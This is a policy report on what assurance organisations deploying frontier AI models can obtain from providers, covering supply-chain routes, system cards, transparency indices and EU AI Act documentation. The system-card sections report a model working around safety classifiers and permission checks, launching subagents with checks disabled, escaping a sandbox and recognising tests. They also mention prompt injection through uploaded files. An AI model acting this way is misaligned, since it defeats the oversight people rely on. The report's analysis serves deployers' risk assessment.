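# What assurance deployers can obtain from frontier AI model providers

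## The supply chain and what a deployer needs to know

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train them and sell access to others. These companies are called frontier model providers, or providers for short. Deployers are the far more numerous organizations, such as hospitals, banks, public agencies and insurers, that use a provider's model in their own work and answer to the people that work affects. A deployer did not train the model and usually cannot look inside it, but must decide whether to rely on it. To do so, it needs assurance, meaning justified confidence in a claim about the model. That confidence can come from evidence that the claim is true, from somebody's liability if it is false, or from both.

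Other firms often stand in between. An integrator builds a product on a provider's model and sells the product to deployers. An intermediary, usually a cloud platform, gives deployers access to models that other companies trained. The lawyer Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also counts fine-tuners, who take an existing model and train it further on data of their own, and notes that one company can hold several of these roles at once. A broader map in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) has six groups, from the owners of computing infrastructure to consumers. (EU law has its own definitions of the parties, with duties attached to each.)

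### A claims assistant

A hypothetical regional insurer builds a claims assistant on a frontier model. The assistant reads a claim file (forms, repair invoices, perhaps a medical report), summarises it and drafts a reply, and a human claims handler decides. The insurer's software sends text to the model and gets text back over the internet, through the provider's application programming interface (API). The insurer pays $300,000 a year for one million requests, or 30 cents each, and sends roughly 2,700 a day.

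That price does not reflect the possible harm. If one answer in a thousand contained a serious error, the handlers would receive about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. A wrongly refused $50,000 claim would cost the policyholder as much as the insurer pays for about 167,000 requests.

The case is ordinary. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of reported uses were back-office tools, such as software that extracts data from invoices and medical reports. The insurers also reported relying heavily on outside suppliers. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they tend to buy standard products for general needs and build their own applications on third-party or open models for core processes where they want an edge over competitors.

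### Four routes from model to deployer

The invented insurer takes the shortest route. It opens an account with the provider and accepts the provider's commercial terms, which are the only contract about the model. The provider runs the model, and the insurer never holds a copy.

It might instead have gone through the cloud platform where it already keeps its data. On that route, different companies may sell, run and bill for the model. On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic sells its own Claude models, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. A customer who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's terms as well as the general customer agreement with AWS, which hosts and manages Bedrock. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot AI's Kimi and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and the developer is involved only through a licence that the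 customer must also accept.

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, divides the jobs differently again. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reported that Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on Azure, whereas Claude is a third-party marketplace offering. Microsoft says that Anthropic runs Claude's inference (the running of a trained model to produce answers), processes the customer's data and is responsible for the service-level commitments. InfoQ quoted an engineer who finds OpenAI's models much easier to get through approval in German companies because of this difference. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that charges for Claude still appear on the customer's Azure bill. An insurer using Claude through Azure would nonetheless have to put most of its questions to Anthropic rather than Microsoft.

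A third possibility is to buy finished claims software that includes a model. The insurer then contracts with the integrator, which contracts with a provider or a cloud platform. The insurer may have no contract with the company that trained the model but can still be bound by that company's rules. For example, Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) makes the models that the software vendor supplies through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and the model developers' terms. Hyland's customers thus take on obligations that other firms wrote. Depending on the wording, they may also gain claims against those firms, but a vendor can pass on restrictions much more easily than promises.

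*LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a study of language models in emergency settings, points out that packaging and resale further obscure how a developer made a model. An engineer who builds on the model can easily assume that a large company released it because it "works", without asking what working would mean for their task.

The last route is to download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. This is possible only when the developer publishes them, as OpenAI does for gpt-oss. The deployer runs the model on machines it owns or rents, and its only legal agreement with the developer is the licence. The insurer can examine its copy of the model, and no provider can change that copy.

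*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) shows how much that access adds. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, who are academics, drew up a compliance checklist for hiring software with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. With a closed model, the software's builder can remove one attribute at a time from a CV, record how the candidate's score changes, and use whatever the provider has published. With an open model, the builder can also analyse the model's internals to see which features of the CV drove the score. But a developer that has released its weights no longer controls their use, and Teichmann describes how EU law therefore relaxes some of the developer's duties and shifts the burden to whoever deploys the model.

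### What each side cannot see

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows things that matter to the other and that the other cannot check. Deployers are in this position because the provider knows what data it trained the model on, how it trained it, and what its internal tests found, including unpublished results. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) described the consequences in *Information Flow* (2024). In its example, an employer that uses AI in hiring might need to know whether the population in the training data resembles its own applicants, and how the developer guarded against bias.

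NTIA also noted that developers may know little about where and how customers use their systems, and so may make inaccurate claims about them or leave out important limitations. The maker of an image generator, for example, can do little about deepfakes at scale unless it learns how others have adapted the tool and what has gone wrong. In the insurer's case, the provider does not know which kinds of claim come in, how many arrive as bad scans, or whether the handlers read the drafts before sending them. So even a candid provider could not tell the insurer how accurate its assistant will be. It could report how the model did on other tests, but the insurer would have to work out how accurate the assistant is on its own claims. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose guide NTIA cites, divides the work in the same way, with developers documenting what a model can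 and cannot do and deployers using that information to assess the risks of their particular use.

The supply chain involves more than a seller and a buyer, and the provider's own view of it has gaps. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traced the datasets, benchmarks and other models that went into 15 families of models. It recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps removed from the finished model. Flaws can travel along these links. In the paper's example, Anthropic inadvertently trained the initial version of Claude 4 on false statements that Claude 3 had generated, and the new model reproduced them. Integrators and cloud platforms add their own components further down the chain. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a chain in which each party controls some parts and none necessarily sees the whole.

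It also matters whether a fact is hidden before or after the insurer signs. Some facts are already hidden at signing, such as weak results on medical text or a known tendency to invent policy numbers. Disclosure before the sale can fix this, and a trial can help. After signing, the provider might tighten a safety filter so that the assistant starts to refuse injury claims, or save money by serving a compressed copy of the model, and the insurer would see only the answers. Economists call this second problem hidden action, or moral hazard. Documents from the day of purchase can't protect against it. The insurer needs notice of changes, a way to detect them itself, or a version of the model that stays fixed.

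A contract can only partly solve these two problems. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, like other economics textbooks, explains that a contract can only cover what both parties can observe and a court can verify. "The model will not get worse" does not meet that condition. A promise that the model will score at least 95% on 2,000 past claims, which both sides hold, would meet it, though a provider that holds the claims could tune the model to them. Much of the assurance a deployer can obtain therefore depends on whether someone has found a way to measure the property the deployer cares about.

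### The deployer's questions

An insurer that uses a vendor's model remains fully responsible for compliance. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, restated this principle in its July 2026 draft, *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors*. The draft covers models for pricing and underwriting, not claims, but NAIC presents the principle as longstanding. Insurers must judge whether a vendor's model suits their own data and business, validate and monitor it themselves, and secure access by contract to the information they need. Regulators also rely on this access. Mondaq reported that they noted they cannot obtain information about a vendor's model from an insurer that does not have it.

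Seven questions cover most of what the insurer has to find out.

1. How well does the model do this task, for these people? A high score on a public test of medical knowledge says little about whether the assistant can read a dentist's invoice, or whether it serves policyholders who write in a second language as well as it serves the rest.
2. How does it fail, and how could someone misuse it? Respondents to EIOPA's survey named hallucinations, meaning inaccurate outputs, as the leading risk of generative AI. Misuse could come from a claimant who hides instructions to the model in an uploaded document.
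3. What safeguards are in place, and who can alter them? Some sit inside the model, some in filters that the provider or the cloud platform runs around it, and some in the insurer's own software. The insurer controls only its own.
4. Where do the data go, who can read them, and how secure are they? Claim files contain health records. The address of a service settles less than one might think: InfoQ found that a deployment of Claude with a European endpoint in Sweden could still send the actual processing to the United States.
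5. What will change, and when will the model go away? Punzi and colleagues list model updates, outages and shifts in output behaviour among the third-party events that can lead to unfair or erroneous scores. They also ask whether a builder has analysed the risk of updates that it does not control.
6. What has gone wrong, and who will report it? The insurer would want to hear of a data leak, but also of a fault that another customer discovered in the same model last month.
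7. Who pays for harm? The policyholder whose claim the insurer wrongly refused will look to the insurer. Whether the insurer can recover anything from the provider, the integrator or the cloud platform is a separate matter, and on the longer routes it may have no contract with the firm that caused the fault.

The provider is the natural source for most of the answers, but the insurer has to settle the first question largely with its own tests. A small customer also cannot simply insist that the provider answer. Punzi and colleagues observe that providers hold a concentration of technical know-how, evaluation resources and bargaining power that firms further down the chain typically cannot match.

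### Information, evidence and liability

A channel from provider to deployer can supply three things: information, evidence and liability. If the provider tells the insurer that it deletes all prompts after 30 days, the insurer has information. If an independent auditor has examined the deletion records and the insurer can read the findings, it also has evidence that it can check. When the contract contains the 30-day promise and gives the insurer a remedy for breach, someone is liable if the statement is false.

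Each of these has weaknesses on its own. A bare statement is backed only by the provider's reputation. Evidence goes out of date, since an audit of last year's records does not cover this year's. Liability seems the strongest of the three, but the insurer can use it only if it finds out about the breach and can prove it, and a promise deters the provider only to the extent that breaking it would be expensive. For question 4, the insurer could reasonably hope for all three. For question 1, which concerns its own claims and policyholders, it would do well to get some information from the provider and produce the evidence itself.

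NTIA draws a related distinction between information that developers "push" out, such as reports, and information that others "pull" from a system through access to it. It recommends a mix of both. Because AI systems keep changing, it says developers should keep updating their reports and may need to keep access open. Access lets a deployer gather evidence beyond what the provider chose to report.

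A deployer has to judge every channel, from a system card (the long report that a provider publishes with a new model) to a clause that a large buyer negotiates, on all three counts for each question, because a single document can be strong on one question and weak on another. For example, in its terms for Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic commits to defending paying customers against third parties' intellectual property claims, so there is a liable party for part of question 7. On question 1, however, it leaves the customer to evaluate whether the outputs suit its use, and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate.

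## Model cards and system cards

Providers publish a model card or a much longer system card with most new models. The insurer can read it for free before signing a contract. The card describes the model and reports its test results, mostly from the provider's own tests, so it is mainly a source of information. If outside testers contributed, the card also contains some evidence, though a reader can rarely rerun their tests. Whether the provider is liable for a false statement in a card depends on the contract (see the section on warranties).

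### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They had narrow models in mind, and their examples were a classifier that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores online comments for toxicity. Each card would be a short document stating who built the model, what it should and should not be used for, which data its developers used, and how well it performed. They wanted results broken down by group, such as age or skin type, because a good average can hide poor performance for some groups.

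The format spread through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for anyone to download. Mitchell later joined the company, which made the card a standard file alongside each model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sections on bias, risks and limitations remain optional, and that developers often write little in them.

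System cards, unlike model cards, were developed for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use and which customers receive together with the provider's filters, instructions and monitoring. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, described the risks that testers had found and what the company had done about them in training and in the service. System cards now also document the decision to release a model. Anthropic, for instance, reports whether a new model has crossed the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's own rules for catastrophic risks.

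"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a format for people deciding whether a model suits a particular use. System cards are mostly for readers judging whether the provider should have released the model at all. An insurer will find information relevant to its concerns in a system card, but it is scattered, often in sections whose titles don't suggest it.

### One card, part by part

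Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos have identical weights but different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block some biology and cybersecurity requests. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos, which is available to vetted organisations. The insurer would be using Fable. Anthropic's November card for the 5.2 versions has its sections in the same order, according to the section numbers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

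The table gives the approximate length of each part and the questions, from the insurer's list of seven, on which it has some bearing.

| Part | Pages | Insurer's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | 1 (performance), barely |
| RSP evaluations | 31 | 2 (misuse), extreme cases only |
| Cyber | 14 | 2 (misuse), 3 (safeguards) |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | 1 (fairness), 2, 3 |
| Agentic safety | 13 | 2 (hidden instructions) |
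| Alignment assessment | 49 | 2 (failures), 6 (incidents) |
| Model welfare | 27 | None |
| Capabilities | 40 | 1 (performance) |

In the introduction, Anthropic describes the training data in a paragraph. It names material from the open web, datasets of which only some are public, and artificial data that other models produced. An insurer could not tell from this whether the data resemble its policyholders. Anthropic also mentions there that output quality varies by language.

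The RSP part covers catastrophic risks, so it is of little help to a claims department. Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also raises its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what people intended) from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

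Deployers can use the cyber part to decide what to test before launch. Anthropic screens requests with classifiers, or automated filters, which it has deliberately set to err on the side of blocking, and it expects them to stop some harmless requests. They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, a model from the company's cheaper line. A forensic report on a ransomware attack might well trigger one, so an insurer that sells cyber cover can test for this before launch.

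The safeguards and harmlessness part covers tests of harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias. Fable's sibling model Mythos rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The bias tests include the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions. A good score is reassuring, but the insurer needs its own claim files to find out whether two policyholders with the same damage get the same draft letter.

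The agentic safety part covers models that act through tools, for example by writing code or operating a browser. It includes results on prompt injection, the hidden-instructions attack in question 2. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external benchmark of these attacks. Anthropic's tests by product type cover coding, computer use and browsing, so a deployer whose assistant reads uploaded claim forms has to infer its robustness from those results.

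The alignment assessment is the longest part and probably the most useful to the insurer, since several of its findings describe ordinary errors. The model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs it never received or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it more often follows instructions to state something it recognizes as false, if it rates the falsehood as fairly harmless. On factual questions answered from memory, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 did, and so gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic's net score for the two models is about the same, but the extra incorrect answers are a step backwards for a claims handler who would much rather see a blank than an invented policy number.

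This part also reports problems found before release. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching subordinate agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester saw it exploit a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated test environment) to read files it should not have reached. At that rate, the insurer's one million requests a year would produce fewer than 100 cases, but the figure comes from Anthropic's internal work, and the insurer's assistant only drafts replies and has no permissions to get around. This is a fair start on question 6, but it covers only the period up to launch, so the insurer would still need another way to hear about faults that customers find afterwards.

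The welfare part concerns the model's own apparent preferences and distress, and the insurer can skip it.

The forty pages on capabilities mainly cover software engineering, mathematics, science and long tasks for agents. The closest material to claims work is some tests of office work and document reading, the healthcare benchmarks and the results in various languages. Healthcare and languages together take up about three pages. No heading in the table of contents mentions insurance, invoices or claims, which is to be expected because the model is also used by biologists and game designers.

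The card has no section on where customers' data goes (question 4), when Anthropic will retire the model (question 5) or who pays for harm (question 7). Providers cover these in other documents.

### OpenAI's and Google's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is organised a little more helpfully for deployers. Health and hallucinations each have their own section near the front, though together they fill only about three pages. The hallucinations section reports performance on cases that users had flagged, which are closer to real work than exam questions are. Another test, listed under deceptive interactions with users, gives the model a broken search tool. The result would be useful to an insurer whose policy database sometimes goes offline.

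OpenAI devotes about 28 pages to monitorability, meaning how well people or other software can detect misbehaviour, for example from the model's written reasoning. Anthropic covers similar matters in its alignment assessment. Both companies report work by outsiders. OpenAI's outside alignment testers include the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI's September system card began its assessment of catastrophic risks, which OpenAI calls preparedness, on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, puts this assessment right after the opening material. The newer card is a set of web pages with a change log at the top, so returning readers can at least see what OpenAI has changed.

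Google's cards have been much shorter. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Google's brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, with the 150 pages that Anthropic published for its own model the same month. He complained that both companies described tests without sharing the results, Google more often. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) are more favourable to Google in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They found detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety evaluations in the Gemini 3 documentation, though they rated OpenAI's safety evaluations the most extensive and Anthropic's reporting on the whole system the most granular. The three companies' documents therefore differ in content, and a buyer comparing them could easily assume that a longer document is a more candid one.

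### What studies of disclosure have measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest measurement, covering everything a company makes public, including its cards. It gives 13 companies scores out of 100, based on indicators about the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not, so the researchers searched for the information themselves. The companies could then respond.

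The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023. Part of the drop came from changes to the index, as Wan and colleagues used new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. But most of the companies scored in both years also fell: Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

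The details matter more to a deployer than the ranking. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They published many test results, but often with too little about the method for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a reader can't rule out that a model had seen some of the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI also differed on question 4. Anthropic adequately disclosed all but two of the items that OpenAI did, and one of the two was its policy on retaining and deleting data.

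Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher, so the score partly measures a company's effort in reporting. IBM, for example, may be more willing to respond to the index as well as more open about its models. Companies that sell mainly to businesses also scored higher, which suggests that business customers have some influence when they are a company's main market.

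Chae and colleagues studied only the cards of models whose weights anyone can download. Downloading the weights is the insurer's fourth route, and the card may be nearly all it gets that way. They searched the cards of the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for safety terms from a US government list of AI risks. Of the 500 models, 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) had fields specifically about safety. Information security came up for 288 models and harmful bias for only 183.

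The study also found no relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in depth. The developer's identity mattered more: cards for models from Meta and Google contained more safety terms, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. An insurer cannot infer from an open model's popularity that it is well documented.

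Depth here means a count of governance-related keywords, which is a crude measure. A card can gain a keyword by warning that the model "may generate harmful content", which tells the reader almost nothing. Chae and colleagues themselves note that safety sections often omit how the developer tested the model and in what conditions its safety breaks down. If anything, their figures probably overstate how informative the cards are. The researchers also describe a gap in how cards report a model's heritage. Developers often train a model partly on an earlier model's output but rarely say so in any standard way, so a deployer cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from.

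Mamirov and colleagues first examined 100 Hugging Face model cards and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, while about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. They then scored the documentation of 50 open and closed models automatically, for less than $3 in total. Their software searches the web for each item of documentation and has three language models vote on whether it is detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

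Safety topics carry the most weight in the scheme. Documenting hallucinations, for example, is worth up to 4 points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 124 of those points, and they lost 148 of a possible 200 on deceptive behaviour. The large developers scored around 80% overall, while most of the rest scored below 60%.

One of those large developers, xAI, had scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. The two studies measure different things. Much of the index concerns training data, labour, computing and effects on society, where xAI discloses little. Almost half of the Atlas's points go to safety evaluations and critical risks, which are the focus of xAI's card for Grok 4.1. The Atlas also awards points for addressing a topic in detail, and its judges are language models working from search results. Neither study checks whether the statements in a card are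 true or whether the tests are relevant to a given customer's work, so a company could score 100 on either without giving the insurer any evidence of how its model handles dental invoices.

### Why a true result may not carry over

Suppose that a card reports 97% accuracy at extracting figures from documents, and that the number is honest. The test used clean documents in English. At the insurer, 80% of files look like that, and the rest are bad scans or are in another language, on which the model manages 85%. Overall accuracy is then 94.6%. The error rate has gone from 3% to 5.4%, or from 30,000 to 54,000 errors in a million requests. More than half of them fall on the fifth of policyholders with the awkward files. (These numbers are invented, but a breakdown by group of the kind that Mitchell and colleagues wanted would bring such a gap to light.)

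A model's performance also depends on the prompts and tools used with it. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, describes how that model behaves differently from Opus 5 and how to adjust prompts to suit. It gives advice on refusals caused by safeguards, and on complex images and pasted text, which are more or less what a claims assistant receives all day. The same model can therefore do better or worse depending on whether an insurer's developers have read this guide as well as the model card. Anthropic has seen a similar problem in its own testing. In a passage from the Mythos 5.2 card quoted by Mowshowitz, teams of experts using the model on biology tasks ran into operational trouble, which Anthropic traced at least partly to particular products and tools rather than to the model's ability.

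Test results can understate or overstate the protection a customer gets, depending on which safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards that the company applies in production. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but a customer on the live service may be better protected than that figure suggests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its own chat website, because of safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before each conversation. The insurer's developers write their own system prompt, so they would have to supply such instructions themselves.

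A customer who selects one model may receive some responses from another, and the scores in the selected model's card do not apply to those responses. In June 2026 Anthropic revised its card for Claude Fable 5 to describe a safeguard that passes certain requests to an Opus model. The insurer is unlikely to trigger this safeguard because it concerns the development of frontier language models.

#### Who picks the tests

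Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. A provider that runs its own evaluations decides what to test, which settings to use, and how much of the results to publish. Comparisons between companies are weaker still. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or public leaderboards, so two numbers in the same chart may come from quite different set-ups.

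A provider can also be wrong about its own training. Soon after publishing its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. It had written that it trained the model only on the benchmark's public training set, but it had also used the public test set, which an outsider would have had no way to discover. The error did not affect the reported scores, which came from a separate set of puzzles that the model had not trained on.

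#### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently when tested. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could often tell the two apart, even when it did not say so in its output. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quoted this finding and agreed with Anthropic that it was not yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would notice tests more and mention them less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a limitation titled "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

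How much this should worry the insurer depends on what a test measures. A model can't pass an invoice-reading test just by recognising that it is a test. Recognition matters more in tests of honesty or obedience to restrictions, because they are meant to measure what the model chooses to do when it thinks nobody is checking. Those tests make up a large part of the alignment assessment, which was the most useful part of the card for question 2.

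#### Cards that come late, or never change

Providers sometimes publish a card after releasing the model, or never publish one. In spring 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after first making the model available, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. An insurer that started building on the day of release would have had only the launch announcement to rely on.

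Mamirov and colleagues say that developers seldom update their documentation when they change a model, its training or its safeguards. The largest providers do somewhat better, at least with corrections. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic changed the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had rated the risk from misalignment "low" while the body of the card rated it "very low". It also admitted that it had described a change to the grading of one benchmark that it had not yet made when it ran the published tests. After releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised that model's *System Card* (2026) several times within two weeks, in one case lowering a score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

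Anthropic deserves credit for such logs, but they only help readers who go back and check them. The insurer's compliance officer may well have saved a copy of the card in the first week, and that copy will not be updated. Anthropic described Opus 5.5's wider safety margin against attempts to get around its filters as temporary, so the card's information about false alarms should go out of date even if everything goes to plan.

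### The case for cards

Regulators, safety researchers, journalists and competitors also read system cards, so it is a little unfair to judge a card only by what the insurer needs. A card that covered every industry's needs would be far too long. Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that its compliance framework is meant to meet a Californian statute and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. EU law also provides for a separate set of documents for firms that build on a model, which the next section covers. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of the material is unsurprising but has to be there in case something goes wrong. A deployer can view the thirty pages on weapons and autonomy the same way, since they matter to it as a member of the public whether or not they bear on its claims.

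Cards can also be more candid about a model's weaknesses than advertising. On the launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic highlights the best scores yet on its automated audit of behaviour and better resistance to prompt injection. The page leaves out two findings that Anthropic reports in the summary of the card published the same day. The model refused malicious agentic requests least often of the models tested, and it did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations.

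METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, contributed a summary of its own tests to the Opus 5.5 card. It had API access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. METR worked without pay and drafted the summary itself, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. METR discloses these terms and the limits of its work: it was assessing whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic, not whether Anthropic complied with its policies or whether the model was aligned. This is better evidence than a provider's word alone, but it concerns a question that no insurer would ask. Independent audits of developers, which could cover more ground, are discussed later in this report.

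The strongest argument for cards is that they give critics specific claims to dispute. In November 2026 Anthropic published its reasoning for concluding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. Within days Mowshowitz disputed this, citing METR's new estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Companies also have a reason to be careful when they know their claims will be read this closely.

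But the critics are mostly interested in catastrophic risk, so they are much less likely to publish a long post within the week about a doubtful score for reading documents in Portuguese. The insurer would have to check such figures itself, and it is fairly well placed to do so because it has the claim files. It can write a few test cases for each weakness the provider admits, such as abstaining less often or repeating convenient falsehoods. It can also ask the provider's sales team a precise question about any result whose method is missing, though a customer paying $300,000 a year may wait some time for an answer.

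## Documents that the law requires providers to share

Providers decide most of what goes into a system card, but the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and share some of the documentation with companies that build on them. This category includes every frontier model. Narrower laws in California and New York require the largest developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk.

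### From model to system to deployer

The Act distinguishes models from systems. Claude Fable 5.2 is a model, while the claims assistant is a system, which combines a model with prompts, other software and a screen for the handler. The Act uses "provider" for both the company behind a model and the company behind a system, so this report calls the second a "system provider".

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires model providers to draw up documentation, keep it current and make it available to system providers who intend to use the model (European Commission, *Article 53*, consolidated text). The documentation must give system providers "a good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum contents (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Annex 12*). Most of the items are basic, such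 as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use rules and release date.

The Act requires a second document only for high-risk systems. These are systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Under Article 13, the system provider must give the deployer instructions for use. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, the circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. This information is far closer to what the insurer's first two questions ask for than anything in Annex XII. The deployer must follow the instructions. Teichmann adds that the deployer must keep the system's logs for at least six months and stop using the system if it poses a risk.

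An insurer in the EU that builds the assistant itself is both system provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name (quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* page). According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, this also applies if the insurer hires a software firm to write the code but puts the system into service itself. In both cases, the insurer can claim the Article 53 documentation. If it buys finished claims software instead, the documentation goes to the integrator, and Article 53 gives the insurer no right to see it.

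The buyer might not get instructions for use either. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. On a plain reading, an assistant that summarises claims and drafts replies does neither. The Act might therefore not entitle an insurer that buys one to any document about how well the product or the model inside it works.

The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out a rule, which lawmakers amended in July 2026, for deployers that change a system's purpose. If the change makes the system high-risk, as when a deployer starts using an assistant to price health cover, the deployer becomes the system's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. When this happens, the original seller must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The seller can avoid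 these obligations by including one sentence in its terms that clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Fine-tuning the model on old claim letters would not normally make the insurer a model provider. Under Commission guidance from July 2025, which the law firm CMS summarises in *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification is substantial. As a rule, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

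### The Model Documentation Form

Annex XII lists the information that providers must share, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes a *Model Documentation Form* for recording it, in its Transparency chapter. Independent experts drafted the Code. The Commission published it in July 2025 and accepts it as a voluntary way to show compliance. Boxes beside each field of the form show whether the answer is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), national authorities or companies that build on the model. Providers should give those companies the information meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office and national authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it and states a legal basis and purpose.

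| Subject | Companies that build on the model get | Only authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names of the provider, the model and its versions; release dates; earlier models that the provider adapted | Proof of authenticity |
| Properties | Architecture, in about 20 words; types and maximum sizes of input and output; number of parameters, as a range | More precise number of parameters; design specifications |
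| Distribution | Channels through which they can get the model; type of licence; any other assets on offer, such as code | Full list of channels, with the level of access each gives; the licence itself |
| Use | Acceptable use policy; intended or restricted uses; kinds of system the model suits; technical requirements for integration | Nothing |
| Training process | Nothing | Methods; reasons for the main choices |
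| Data | Types of data; broad sources, such as web crawling or user data; how the provider cleaned and processed them | How the provider obtained and selected the data; quantities; subjects, places and languages covered; steps to detect unsuitable sources and bias |
| Computing and energy | Nothing | Training time; computing power and energy for training; computing power for running the model |

The form recommends lengths for most of the written answers. These total about 1,100 words for answers that go to companies building on the model and 1,900 for answers that go only to authorities. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, so a customer of a large provider may learn little from the form that the provider has not already published.

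The split is unfortunate for the insurer. Part of its first question was whether the model will serve policyholders who write in a second language, but the fields on bias and on the languages in the training data go only to authorities. The insurer will, however, learn how the provider filtered out advertisements.

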